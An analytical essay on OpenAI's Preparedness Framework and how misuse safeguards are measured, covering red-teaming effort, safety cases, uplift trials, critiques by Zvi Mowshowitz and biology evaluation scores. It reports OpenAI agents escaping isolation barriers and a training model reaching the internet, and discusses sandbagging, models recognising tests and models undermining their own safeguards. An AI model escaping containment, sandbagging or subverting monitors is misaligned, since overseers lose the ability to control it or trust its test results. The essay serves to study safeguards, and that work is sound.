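The European Union requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale harm to public health or safety. They can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers who sign it must describe and justify in advance how they will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They normally define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. If they find the risks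 unacceptable, they must take measures such as restricting the model or adding safeguards, then assess it again, before proceeding with development, release or use.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin for what they may have got wrong, including how well their safeguards work. In the invented example, a company might believe its safeguards fail 5% of the time but be unable to rule out 15%. With a proper margin, it would plan for a failure rate closer to 15%, the rate at which 135 deaths a year would be expected. OpenAI's framework calls for an account of "notable limitations" in the evidence, but not for such a margin.

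The code does not supply the number either. Each company writes and applies its own criteria. METR (2025) published a template for a framework based on the code, with separate headings for accepting risk and for the effectiveness of mitigations, and with blanks for the developer to fill in. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter a minimum standard that may shape expectations outside Europe. If so, companies there would be expected to state and defend their criteria. That is more than "sufficiently minimize" requires, but the companies would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

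### Red-team success and effort

OpenAI's framework lists several kinds of evidence that could support a claim about safeguards at the High level. The most obvious is red-teaming, which should be reported as "success per resources", meaning how much testers achieve for a given amount of time or money. A success rate alone is much less informative. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that automated attacks meant to extract a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. That is good evidence that the newer version resists those attacks better, but it doesn't show how long a skilled person would need to succeed.

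*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure the effort needed to get past a model's safeguards. The team included researchers from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to a particular harm. Testers then try to get the model to answer each request, and the developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). The results are plotted as a curve for each tester, showing requests answered against hours spent.

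The timing of a tester's successes matters as well as the average rate. One tester may get an answer every ten hours, while another gets nothing for 200 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and gets every answer within a day. Both might have the same average after 210 hours, but the second has found a method that other people can reuse.

When every tester fails, the developer has to decide how much that proves. If the true success rate of an attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. About 60 failed attempts would support the 5% failure rate in the invented example, and about 6,000 would support a rate of 0.05%.

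The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and that they resemble the attacks the developer is worried about. Red-teaming satisfies neither condition. If ten testers make 6,000 attempts but have only 30 different ideas, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 6,000, and the bound is about 10% rather than 0.05%. Testers also obey the law and stop when their contract ends, whereas attackers are self-selected, may have stolen accounts or money to spend, and can wait for someone else to publish a method.

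Clymer and colleagues partly address this by making the testers more effective than real attackers, so that the results overstate the danger. Testers may submit any input, start with the easiest requests, and search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them. The developer pays them a bonus for success and gives them no shares in the company, since a shareholder may prefer the model to pass. It also drops contractors who do much worse than the others.

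This works best for the attacker Clymer and colleagues consider, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, because a developer can hire people who are better at jailbreaking than such a novice. The attackers who could make the most use of a Critical cyber model may include professional criminal groups and intelligence services, and a developer can be much less confident of hiring people better than them.

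### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much the model helps people when its safeguards are switched off. Researchers give some participants this model and others only ordinary tools, then compare what the two groups achieve. The comparison is the best available evidence on the difference between 0.1% and 1% in the invented example. It also helps decide whether the model needs strong safeguards at all, because they matter much less if the unprotected model barely helps.

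No trial is likely to measure such small chances directly. To distinguish a 0.1% success rate from a 1% rate with reasonable reliability, researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group, all working on something as difficult as the real project. They also can't ask anyone to build a real weapon, so they test harmless substitutes or single stages of the work, such as a laboratory technique. Experts then have to judge what success on those tests implies about the whole project. A model might help greatly with each of five stages, while almost everyone still fails at a sixth that nobody tested.

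A trial's results also go out of date quickly, because people learn to use models better and other software makes the models more useful. Since the researchers switch the safeguards off, even a perfect trial cannot measure how often the safeguards fail.

### Evidence from monitoring, repairs and bans

For classifiers and human monitors, OpenAI asks for precision and recall. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the monitor catches, so a recall of 90% means a missed-detection rate of 10%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A developer needs both, because a monitor that flags every request will catch all the harmful ones.

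A developer can measure recall on a test set because it knows which requests in the set are harmful. In actual use, it does not know which harmful requests it has missed. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a classifier, that ten requests in every million are malicious and the classifier catches nine. To find the tenth by random checks, reviewers would have to read about a million unflagged requests. Developers can search more efficiently, for instance by reviewing the whole history of accounts they have banned, but this only finds missed requests from people they already know about. Recall on a test set can also be misleading, because if the experts who wrote the set failed to think of some route to harm, the monitor can miss it without lowering its score.

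The time a developer takes to repair a weakness is easier to measure, at least after someone has reported it. To get more evidence from rare events, Clymer and colleagues suggest that when a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer create variations of it and give each to a different tester, to see how many still work after the repair. One discovery then yields many trials, though the trials are all similar. Detection time is harder to measure. A developer could have testers use an undisclosed jailbreak and see how long its monitors take to notice, but the average may underestimate how long they would take to notice an attacker who makes only three requests a week.

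Clymer and colleagues would test separately whether banned users can come back, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. During the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them but lets them continue. Another team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks, and the developer adds the time this takes to a main tester's total for each ban. If a new account takes eight hours and a tester would have been banned five times, the developer adds 40 hours to the time that tester needed to succeed.

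The second team cannot legally buy a stolen identity, though a criminal might. Clymer and colleagues leave experts to estimate the effect of such strategies. Records of real bans do not solve this problem, because they count only the returning users whom the company has recognised. A low count may mean either that the checks work or that people are getting round them.

### Incident records

Evidence from use after release avoids many of these problems because the users are real and some are real attackers. OpenAI's framework would use the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments as evidence, and it suggests releasing a model to gradually wider groups while watching for abuse. AI Lab Watch argues that people will probably misuse a hosted model on a small scale before a large one, and that the developer will notice and can withdraw it. If that is right, finding no misuse is reassuring,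 and any misuse found would alert the developer early enough to act.

The argument is stronger for harm that starts small and grows. A criminal group that uses a model against small companies may well attract attention before it attacks a national power grid. But a person making a biological weapon has no obvious reason to start with a small attack, and the first visible sign could be the outbreak. Someone with a previously unknown exploit also has good reason to save it for a valuable target.

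A record without disasters proves very little about rare disasters. By a version of the rule of three, three years without an event show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about one a year. That is more than 200 times the 0.0045 in the invented example. Confirming 0.0045 from experience alone would take about 670 years without an event, with the same model, safeguards and attackers throughout. A developer can learn more from near misses because they are more common, provided that it investigates them and outsiders learn of them.

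### A safety case for misuse safeguards

No single kind of evidence is enough, so a developer has to combine several kinds in an argument, which engineers in defence and other industries call a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the definition to AI, where the aim is to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". The simplest argument is that the model can't give dangerous help. A developer can't use that argument for a model with High or Critical capabilities, so the safety case has to rest on the safeguards.

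Clymer and colleagues work through such a case for a hypothetical developer. They follow five steps from the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan how to keep checking them after release, and justify the conclusion that all this is enough.

The developer starts by choosing a kind of harm, a type of attacker and a maximum risk, which Clymer and colleagues call T. They do not say what T should be. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, and they count an attempt if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The safeguards include refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, bans and reports to the police. The developer also pays for reported jailbreaks and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours to resist new ones.

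The developer then tests the safeguards and turns the results into an estimate of risk. The calculation treats safeguards mainly as something that costs attackers time. Expected damage per year is:

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time t, and f(t) is the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates the uplift, which is the damage with the protected model minus the damage that would occur with no model. The uplift must be below T.

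The safeguards change p(t). If an unprotected user needs 30 days to reach a certain chance of success, and the red-team curves show that bypassing the safeguards would take another 60, a user of the protected model needs 90 days for the same chance. In a hypothetical example, half of the attackers give up after 30 days and half after 90, and the safeguards triple the time needed to reach any given chance of success.

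| Chance of success | Attackers who spend 30 days | Attackers who spend 90 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Model without safeguards | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Model with safeguards | 0% | 0.5% | 0.25% |

The unprotected model raises the average chance by 0.9 percentage points, and the protected one by 0.15. The safeguards prevent five-sixths of the added risk by making short projects useless and long ones less productive, but they don't completely stop any determined attacker. The result depends heavily on the attackers' patience. If all of them were willing to spend 270 days, tripling the time would still leave them 90 days of useful work and a 1.5% chance.

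These estimates apply to the safeguards as they were when the developer tested them, so Clymer and colleagues add rules for releasing and monitoring the model. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below T, and keeps red-teaming for as long as the model is available. If a forecast shows the risk rising above T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

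To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to pass T, because novices who have just gained full access still have a lot of work to do. The developer therefore has time to respond. They assume the jailbreak does not increase the number of attempts, which seems optimistic if news of it spreads widely.

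The finished case is a tree of claims, and T holds only if all the main ones are true:

- The model cannot cause this class of harm by any route other than the one the developer tested.
- The tests and the calculation overstate the risk rather than understate it.
- The developer will notice a rising risk and respond within the month.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as people can use the model.

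Laying the argument out makes it much easier to attack. A critic can ask whether the harmful requests were representative or whether the testers were good enough, instead of arguing about whether the model feels safe. It also shows how much rests on opinion, because for several claims, including that the requests are representative and that the inputs to the calculation are cautious, the only evidence Clymer and colleagues list is expert assessment. They call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn that making every assumption pessimistic could lead to constant false alarms. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as similarly cautious about safety cases for training runs, calling them an "aspirational north star" and conceding that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

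The method also fits some dangers better than others, because Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker needs many answers over days or weeks. They say a case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and leave harms that happen quickly as an open question. Biological projects at the High level mostly fit the assumption, but an attack that needs only one finished exploit from a Critical cyber model does not.

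## The argument that layered safeguards are enough, and the argument that they are not

OpenAI makes its case for releasing dangerous models behind safeguards in section 4 and Appendix C of its 2025 framework and in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its post of 18 November 2026. In the framework, OpenAI wrote that it had so far been confident its models were safe to release because, even without safeguards, they were not capable enough in biology or cybersecurity to cause severe harm. It expected this to stop being true soon, and it would then have to rely on safeguards to prevent such harm.

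Neither text contains a formal argument, but between them they commit the company to five claims:

1. OpenAI can list the plausible ways in which a particular release could lead to severe harm.
2. It can close each of these routes by making the model resist misuse, by monitoring how people use it, or by limiting who has access.
3. It can measure how well each safeguard works before release.
4. After release, it will notice and repair failures before they lead to severe harm.
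5. The risk that remains is acceptable.

OpenAI applies the same test to High and Critical models, so the argument that layered safeguards are enough has to hold for both. Zvi Mowshowitz disputed most of that argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* in April 2025. OpenAI has since expressed its own doubts about several of the argument's claims.

### Listing the routes to harm

The framework's examples of routes to severe harm include professional hackers automating their attacks and terrorists asking a model why their work on a biological weapon has gone wrong. Testers need some list of this kind to know what to attack.

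Mowshowitz thinks that preparing only for moves one can describe in advance is "doomed". OpenAI's 2023 framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a category of risk. The 2025 version does not, and OpenAI would instead revise the framework once a new danger becomes known. Mowshowitz accepts that listing dangers can work for models whose actions people can anticipate, but he expects it to fail against an opponent who is smarter than the defender or knows more.

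How much this matters depends on the opponent. A novice who wants to make a known biological weapon knows less than the experts OpenAI consults, and those experts know the stages of the work well, so the list of routes open to that novice may be nearly complete. A Critical cyber model is different because a model can reach that level by devising novel attacks from only a general goal. OpenAI describes novel cyber operations as "unpredictable and scarce" in its own table. A list made in advance can't include attacks that are dangerous because nobody has thought of them.

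OpenAI could reply that some safeguards work even against attacks no one foresaw. Identity checks keep unverified people from using a capability, regardless of their intent, and a network barrier blocks traffic regardless of its purpose. This is partly right, but trusted users have already passed the identity checks, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents got through the barriers that were supposed to isolate them.

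Mowshowitz also objects that the list omits some kinds of harm. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, partly because it did not think the harm met the framework's criteria, which cover only immediate or irremediable harms. He argues that an extremely persuasive model could make the harm it causes irreversible by persuading the people who would have to stop it.

### Closing each route

Mowshowitz objects to the protections against misuse because "no one knows how to make such defenses robust". OpenAI comes close to agreeing. It warns in its appendix that many of the techniques listed there require further research, and it says that, during research, it can't yet rely on alignment alone, meaning training the model to behave as its developers intend.

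OpenAI's answer is to use several imperfect protections together. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four in the November post. OpenAI aligns the model, limits the files, tools and networks it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors for abnormal behaviour so that people can intervene. If one protection fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or raise an alarm. The company relies on different protections at different stages:

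| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by employees | Everyday work outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Wide use by individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Isolation is a main protection during research but not once the model is released, because customers' agents need access to customers' systems to be useful. OpenAI then depends more on alignment, at the same time that the people most determined to make the model misbehave gain access to it.

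OpenAI does have reasons to be stricter during research than after release. Models at the research stage have not finished their safety training, and researchers may run them on an unusual scale. In one case, 10,000 agents worked on a single mathematical problem. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. A released model has had more training and more review. OpenAI also counts its trusted-access programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, as protection after release.

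Even so, a combination of safeguards that works for one model may not work for the next. InfoCom reports that OpenAI found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. OpenAI therefore wants the criteria for passing the first of its proposed industry-wide capability limits to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. If OpenAI is right, the same monitors will provide less protection with each new model.

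To address harm by the model itself, OpenAI can assume that the model is misaligned and show that it still couldn't carry out the harm, so it doesn't have to show that the model is aligned. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but doubts that the defences will hold. He is most alarmed by the framework's plan for models that undermine their own safeguards, for instance by deceiving people or planting weaknesses in the code meant to constrain them. OpenAI would require safeguards that hold up despite this. Mowshowitz asks why anyone would consider releasing such a model. His position seems right for a model that has tried to undermine its safeguards, but it is harder to apply to one that merely could, which may eventually include most leading models.

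He also noticed that the framework's main table requires safeguards against misalignment for High cyber capability but not for High biological capability. Another part of the framework partly fills this gap by proposing a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High or Critical in any tracked field, as a possible response to models that can act alone for long periods.

### Measuring safeguards before release

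Tests of misuse safeguards depend on the testers' skill and on the harmful requests they try. Measuring whether a model will behave as intended is even harder. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter, so the company relies on fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour.

One problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In a recent OpenAI study, tests made some models look less safe than they were, although one might expect the opposite. These models, which did a lot of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself), respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was informative.

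That result supports using tests to compare two models. It gives less support to estimates of how often either will misbehave, which are needed to judge whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI also warns that the problem changes with each generation, since a new model may easily detect that a test environment is artificial when its predecessor did not.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which the framework calls sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI's staff must either find a test that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Mowshowitz worries that the limit won't be cautious enough when it matters, or that nobody will notice the sandbagging.

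In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when its attempts succeed.) OpenAI says full safety cases are hard to make rigorous because each level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines don't cover release, so they do little to show what evidence would be enough for a model that customers already use.

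Outside assessors could make OpenAI's measurements more credible. On 16 November 2026, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

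Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes these projects but finds they fall well short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give assessors the same access as employees. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

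The first round of assessments concentrates on training and internal use. It should help show whether OpenAI can contain its own models, but it will provide less evidence about whether a determined customer can get dangerous help from a released one. OpenAI says that outside parties separately test its most capable models' protections against misuse before release.

### Repairing failures in time

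OpenAI tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, so its claim that it will repair failures in time may seem to contradict its own rules.

The contradiction disappears if the developer repairs a safeguard after it fails but before the harm happens. The framework's criterion describes an outcome "once realized", and a person may need months of work after the first forbidden answer to reach that outcome. An attentive developer probably has time to stop a novice's biological project, but may not have time to stop a cyberattack.

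OpenAI's published response times are encouraging, but they come from its own research systems. In September 2026, monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Stopping the work still took two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports.

OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its newer monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The replay shows that the monitors can recognise the behaviour, but not how quickly people would have acted on the alert. Detection is easier inside OpenAI, where a research model that reaches the internet has clearly broken the rules, than among customers,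 whose agents may be probing a server as part of a security test its owner paid for.

After release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for abuse across many accounts. It investigates every failed safeguard, even if no harm followed. The framework also provides a fast track for decisions when a severe risk develops quickly. But the 2025 version gave lower priority to safety drills, in favour of continuous red-teaming. Red-teaming is probably better at finding weaknesses in safeguards, but a drill could show whether managers would suspend a popular product when the evidence is incomplete.

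### Accepting the remaining risk

Even if the safeguards work well, some risk remains, and under OpenAI's framework the chief executive decides whether to accept it. Mowshowitz summarizes this as "It's Sam Altman's call." He would give a veto each to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership, the board and the preparedness team, which OpenAI has since dissolved. He also notes that the leadership can change the framework itself, but credits OpenAI for not pretending otherwise.

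He worries that the people who decide whether to release a model are under commercial pressure to do so. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit against OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes Bonta's claim that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is one side's account in a legal dispute, but the commercial incentive to release exists however the court rules.

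OpenAI's leadership will sometimes accept a commercial disadvantage for the sake of safety. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. This is better evidence than there was in April 2025, when Mowshowitz wrote that every precaution in the framework made good business sense, and that he saw no sign of OpenAI doing anything that was bad for business because it was safer. However, the pause came after a failure that the company had already detected, and these decisions don't show how large a disadvantage it would accept.

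Altman and Greg Brockman want shared industry standards so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind those that take fewer. This suggests that they think competition affects safety decisions. They also say that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The same reasoning seems to apply to the smaller question of how much risk of mass death a company may impose on people who have never heard of its safety framework.

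One clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. Mowshowitz considers the clause understandable but worries that two companies could each call the other reckless. He would require OpenAI to name the rival and to have a trusted third party confirm that its own safeguards include everything the rival's do and more. Without such a check, OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions for relaxing its safeguards have been met, even though it benefits from relaxing them.

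### Why Mowshowitz expects the layers to fail

Mowshowitz's main argument begins with the limit on risk in OpenAI's 2023 framework. The framework also barred the company from continuing to train a model while its risk remained Critical, but did not explain how OpenAI would reduce that risk. Mowshowitz had hoped that writing a plan would make OpenAI realise that its existing methods were inadequate and that it would have to remove the dangerous capability or invent something better. Instead, OpenAI proposed stronger versions of those methods, including identity checks and perhaps a limited release.

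He agrees that these measures matter and would make misuse "a lot harder". But since nobody knows how to make them robust, he thinks they probably provide only "mitigation and time". He expects the protection to fail if people have access for long enough, especially when the model is substantially above the High threshold.

A hypothetical example shows why the length of access might matter so much. Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance that someone finds a way past the safeguards, and that the developer never repairs the weakness. The chance that someone has found one is then 31% after a year and 67% after three years. If the developer instead repairs each weakness within a month, a method works for only about one month in three years, on average. Mowshowitz's conclusion therefore also assumes either that attackers find weaknesses faster than the developer repairs them, or that a short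 opening is all an attacker needs.

His point about models well above the High threshold doesn't depend on this. Suppose a model just above the threshold can help a novice make a biological weapon, but only over hundreds of exchanges. A novice who occasionally gets an answer past the safeguards will probably still fail. A much better model might give the same help in three answers. Safeguards that miss the same share of requests could then fail to prevent the harm.

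This also explains his one important concession, that OpenAI's approach might work for a model that has only just crossed the High threshold. He doubts that ordinary safeguards can bring a High model down to the risk level that OpenAI used to call "medium" unless the model was "very close to the line beforehand". The dispute over High models is partly about how far a model can improve before the safeguards stop being enough. OpenAI has not published a point between High and Critical at which it would have to strengthen them.

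For Critical models, however, Mowshowitz wrote that he was "unaware of any known safeguards that would be plausibly adequate" and asked OpenAI to say so if it agreed. He thought most of the danger lay at this level and that people were neglecting it because it seemed far away. He also worried about how quickly a model might go from High to Critical in cybersecurity. In 2026 OpenAI's models did so in one step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, Astra.

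His statement describes what one critic knew in April 2025, and it doesn't prove that adequate safeguards are impossible. But OpenAI's framework contained no examples of them either. Answering him would require a published standard for Critical safeguards and evidence that a model's safeguards meet it.

He also insists that safeguards and pauses in development must come before a model reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI partly agrees. Under its framework, staff should start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and should treat even a model only forecast to reach Critical "with extreme caution". But OpenAI is explicitly required to halt development only when a model reaches the Critical threshold, and it may not know that this has happened until weeks of testing are over.

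Delaying misuse could still be a sensible goal if people use the time well. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that rapid advances in AI currently give cyber defenders a possibly temporary advantage, a "defender's window", and that they should use it to find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. If they can, the safeguards on a Critical cyber model only have to last until defenders have repaired enough important systems.

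That depends on how fast the repairs go and how soon the next model arrives. Hospitals and water companies often run old software that they can't easily replace, and a better model may find flaws that the last one missed. Defenders have even less opportunity to prepare for biological threats. Better surveillance and faster vaccine production would help against many diseases, but nobody can vaccinate people against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

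### Withdrawing the model

AI Lab Watch is less worried about misuse in its LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It considers misuse through a hosted service comparatively low-stakes because the developer can withdraw the model, and smaller incidents should give some warning first.

If this is right, it weakens Mowshowitz's case considerably. He expects safeguards to fail when people have access for an extended period, but a developer that responds to the first serious misuse can cut that period short. Weaker safeguards could also be enough, because they would only have to keep the early failures small enough to survive and visible enough to notice, rather than stop every attacker for years.

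For biological misuse, the argument that layered safeguards are enough is strongest if many novices try and most fail. Their repeated requests for help would give OpenAI a chance to notice the misuse and restrict the model before anyone succeeded. The argument is much weaker if the attacker is a careful expert who needs only a few answers and has no reason to start small.

Withdrawing a model also affects only the developer's own copy. It doesn't affect stolen weights or a second model that someone has trained on the first one's answers. OpenAI warns that this kind of copying can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Even answers to harmless coding and defensive security questions may teach the second model skills useful for attacks.

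The developer must also be willing to withdraw the model. By the time a problem appears, thousands of companies may depend on it, including the security teams who use it to find flaws. Withdrawing it would take it away from those teams, perhaps during the attack that prompted the decision. OpenAI could keep it available to trusted defenders, as long as the attacker wasn't using a defender's account.

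AI Lab Watch still seems right that a hosted model OpenAI can restrict within hours is safer than the same model with published weights. But a Critical model could be far safer on OpenAI's servers than anywhere else and still be too dangerous to release.

### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes. Developers could measure how long jailbreaks work before they are fixed, including those that nobody posts online. Trials could show how much forbidden help a novice needs, and how that amount falls as models improve. Records of misuse could show whether small incidents usually come before large ones, and comparisons between tests and real use could show how far to trust the tests. In cybersecurity, researchers could also compare how fast defenders repair flaws with how fast new models find them. If jailbreaks are fixed quickly,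 attackers need a lot of help and early misuse is easy to see, then OpenAI's argument is much stronger at the High level. If attackers need only a few answers and the first sign of failure is a disaster, then Mowshowitz is right that the layers only delay the disaster.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Two people might agree that a release would cause 45 expected deaths a year. One might accept the risk because the model would help develop medicines and fix software that hospitals depend on. The other might think no company should be allowed to impose that risk, or might fear one huge disaster more than many small ones with the same total death toll.

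They might also disagree about what to do while the figures remain unknown. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to stop before the Critical threshold unless it can identify adequate safeguards. OpenAI is prepared to release a Critical model once its leadership judges that the safeguards are sufficient, even though the company admits that its tests are incomplete. Waiting could deny defenders a tool they need, but if OpenAI releases a model too early, nobody may be able to take it back from attackers. More testing can make either mistake less likely, but it can't determine which is worse or whether OpenAI's chief executive should make the decision.

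## Biological misuse: what the evidence shows

Biology suits layered safeguards better than most fields. Few people want to cause mass death with a disease, and because the laboratory work is slow, a developer has many chances to catch each one who tries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of the institute's testing, suggests another advantage, which is that a developer may be able to block a type of dangerous request without hindering much useful work if it has few legitimate uses.

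Nobody can undo a biological attack once the disease is spreading. Because there are few attackers, developers have little experience to learn from. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments, which measure either how much models help people with biology or how hard it is to get past the safeguards.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that stand in for that work, with 39 four-hour sessions to complete them. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet,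 and the rest had only the internet. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models' safety classifiers were off.

Three of the tasks formed a core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

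The results for partial progress differ slightly from the main result. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. The groups differed most in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the other group succeeded, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so the estimate deserves less weight than the main result, but it is probably the best single estimate available.

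The invented example of ten attempts a year assumed that a model raises an attacker's chance of success tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If the model multiplied that chance by only 1.4, it would add 0.0042 events a year without any safeguards, slightly less than the 0.0045 that remained in the example after safeguards had stopped 95% of the misuse. The trial can't establish the real figure, because making a weapon involves a lot that nobody tested. But it suggests that in mid-2025 novices were still getting much less out of these models than the models' test scores implied.

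It matters why the models helped so little, because better models may correct bad advice but may not soon make up for a lack of hands-on skill. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and RAND, a US research organisation, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues also found that participants with AI models asked for the right materials about as often as those without, and that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

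UK AISI's results for an earlier stage of the work are more worrying. In its tests, non-experts using AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan compared with people using only the internet. It also says that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for this link between use and success in one task and found no clear sign of it. Even where the link exists, it may only be because more determined people both ask more questions and succeed more often.

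All of this evidence concerns models from 2025. Astra is more than a year newer than the models in the trial, so the trial's upper limit of 2.62 doesn't apply to it.

### Astra's tests at the High threshold

OpenAI runs four tests for High biological capability, each a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory problems. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three. It exceeded the threshold by the most on a set of 322 virology questions, scoring 56% against a threshold of 31%. The average expert had scored 22%. On a test based on unpublished procedures, Astra scored 48% against a threshold of 36%.

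Astra exceeded the 80% threshold on the third test only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63% to 90%. This is cautious, since a model that refuses to answer may well know the answer. On the fourth test, about errors in published procedures, Astra scored 45% even with refusals counted as correct, below the 54% threshold.

OpenAI describes the High rating as a precaution and says that further laboratory trials could change it. It also thinks that two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative. The larger problem is that these tests measure whether the model knows the answer, while the High threshold depends on whether a novice achieves more with its help. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on biology tests, and participants in their study still struggled. Treating Astra as High still seems right, because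 rating it too low could do much more harm than running safeguards it doesn't need.

### Astra's tests at the Critical threshold

OpenAI looks for Critical capability using four proxies, all of which involve predicting the results of real experiments. Astra fell short on all four.

| What the model has to predict | Astra's best reported score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
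| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How readily existing animal viruses enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will mutate (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

These are clear misses, and on two of the tests Astra did about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reasonably argues that a model that does badly on the human-protein test is probably not good at open-ended design either. In that test, the model sees the results for about half of the changes and has to predict the rest, which is easier than designing something new.

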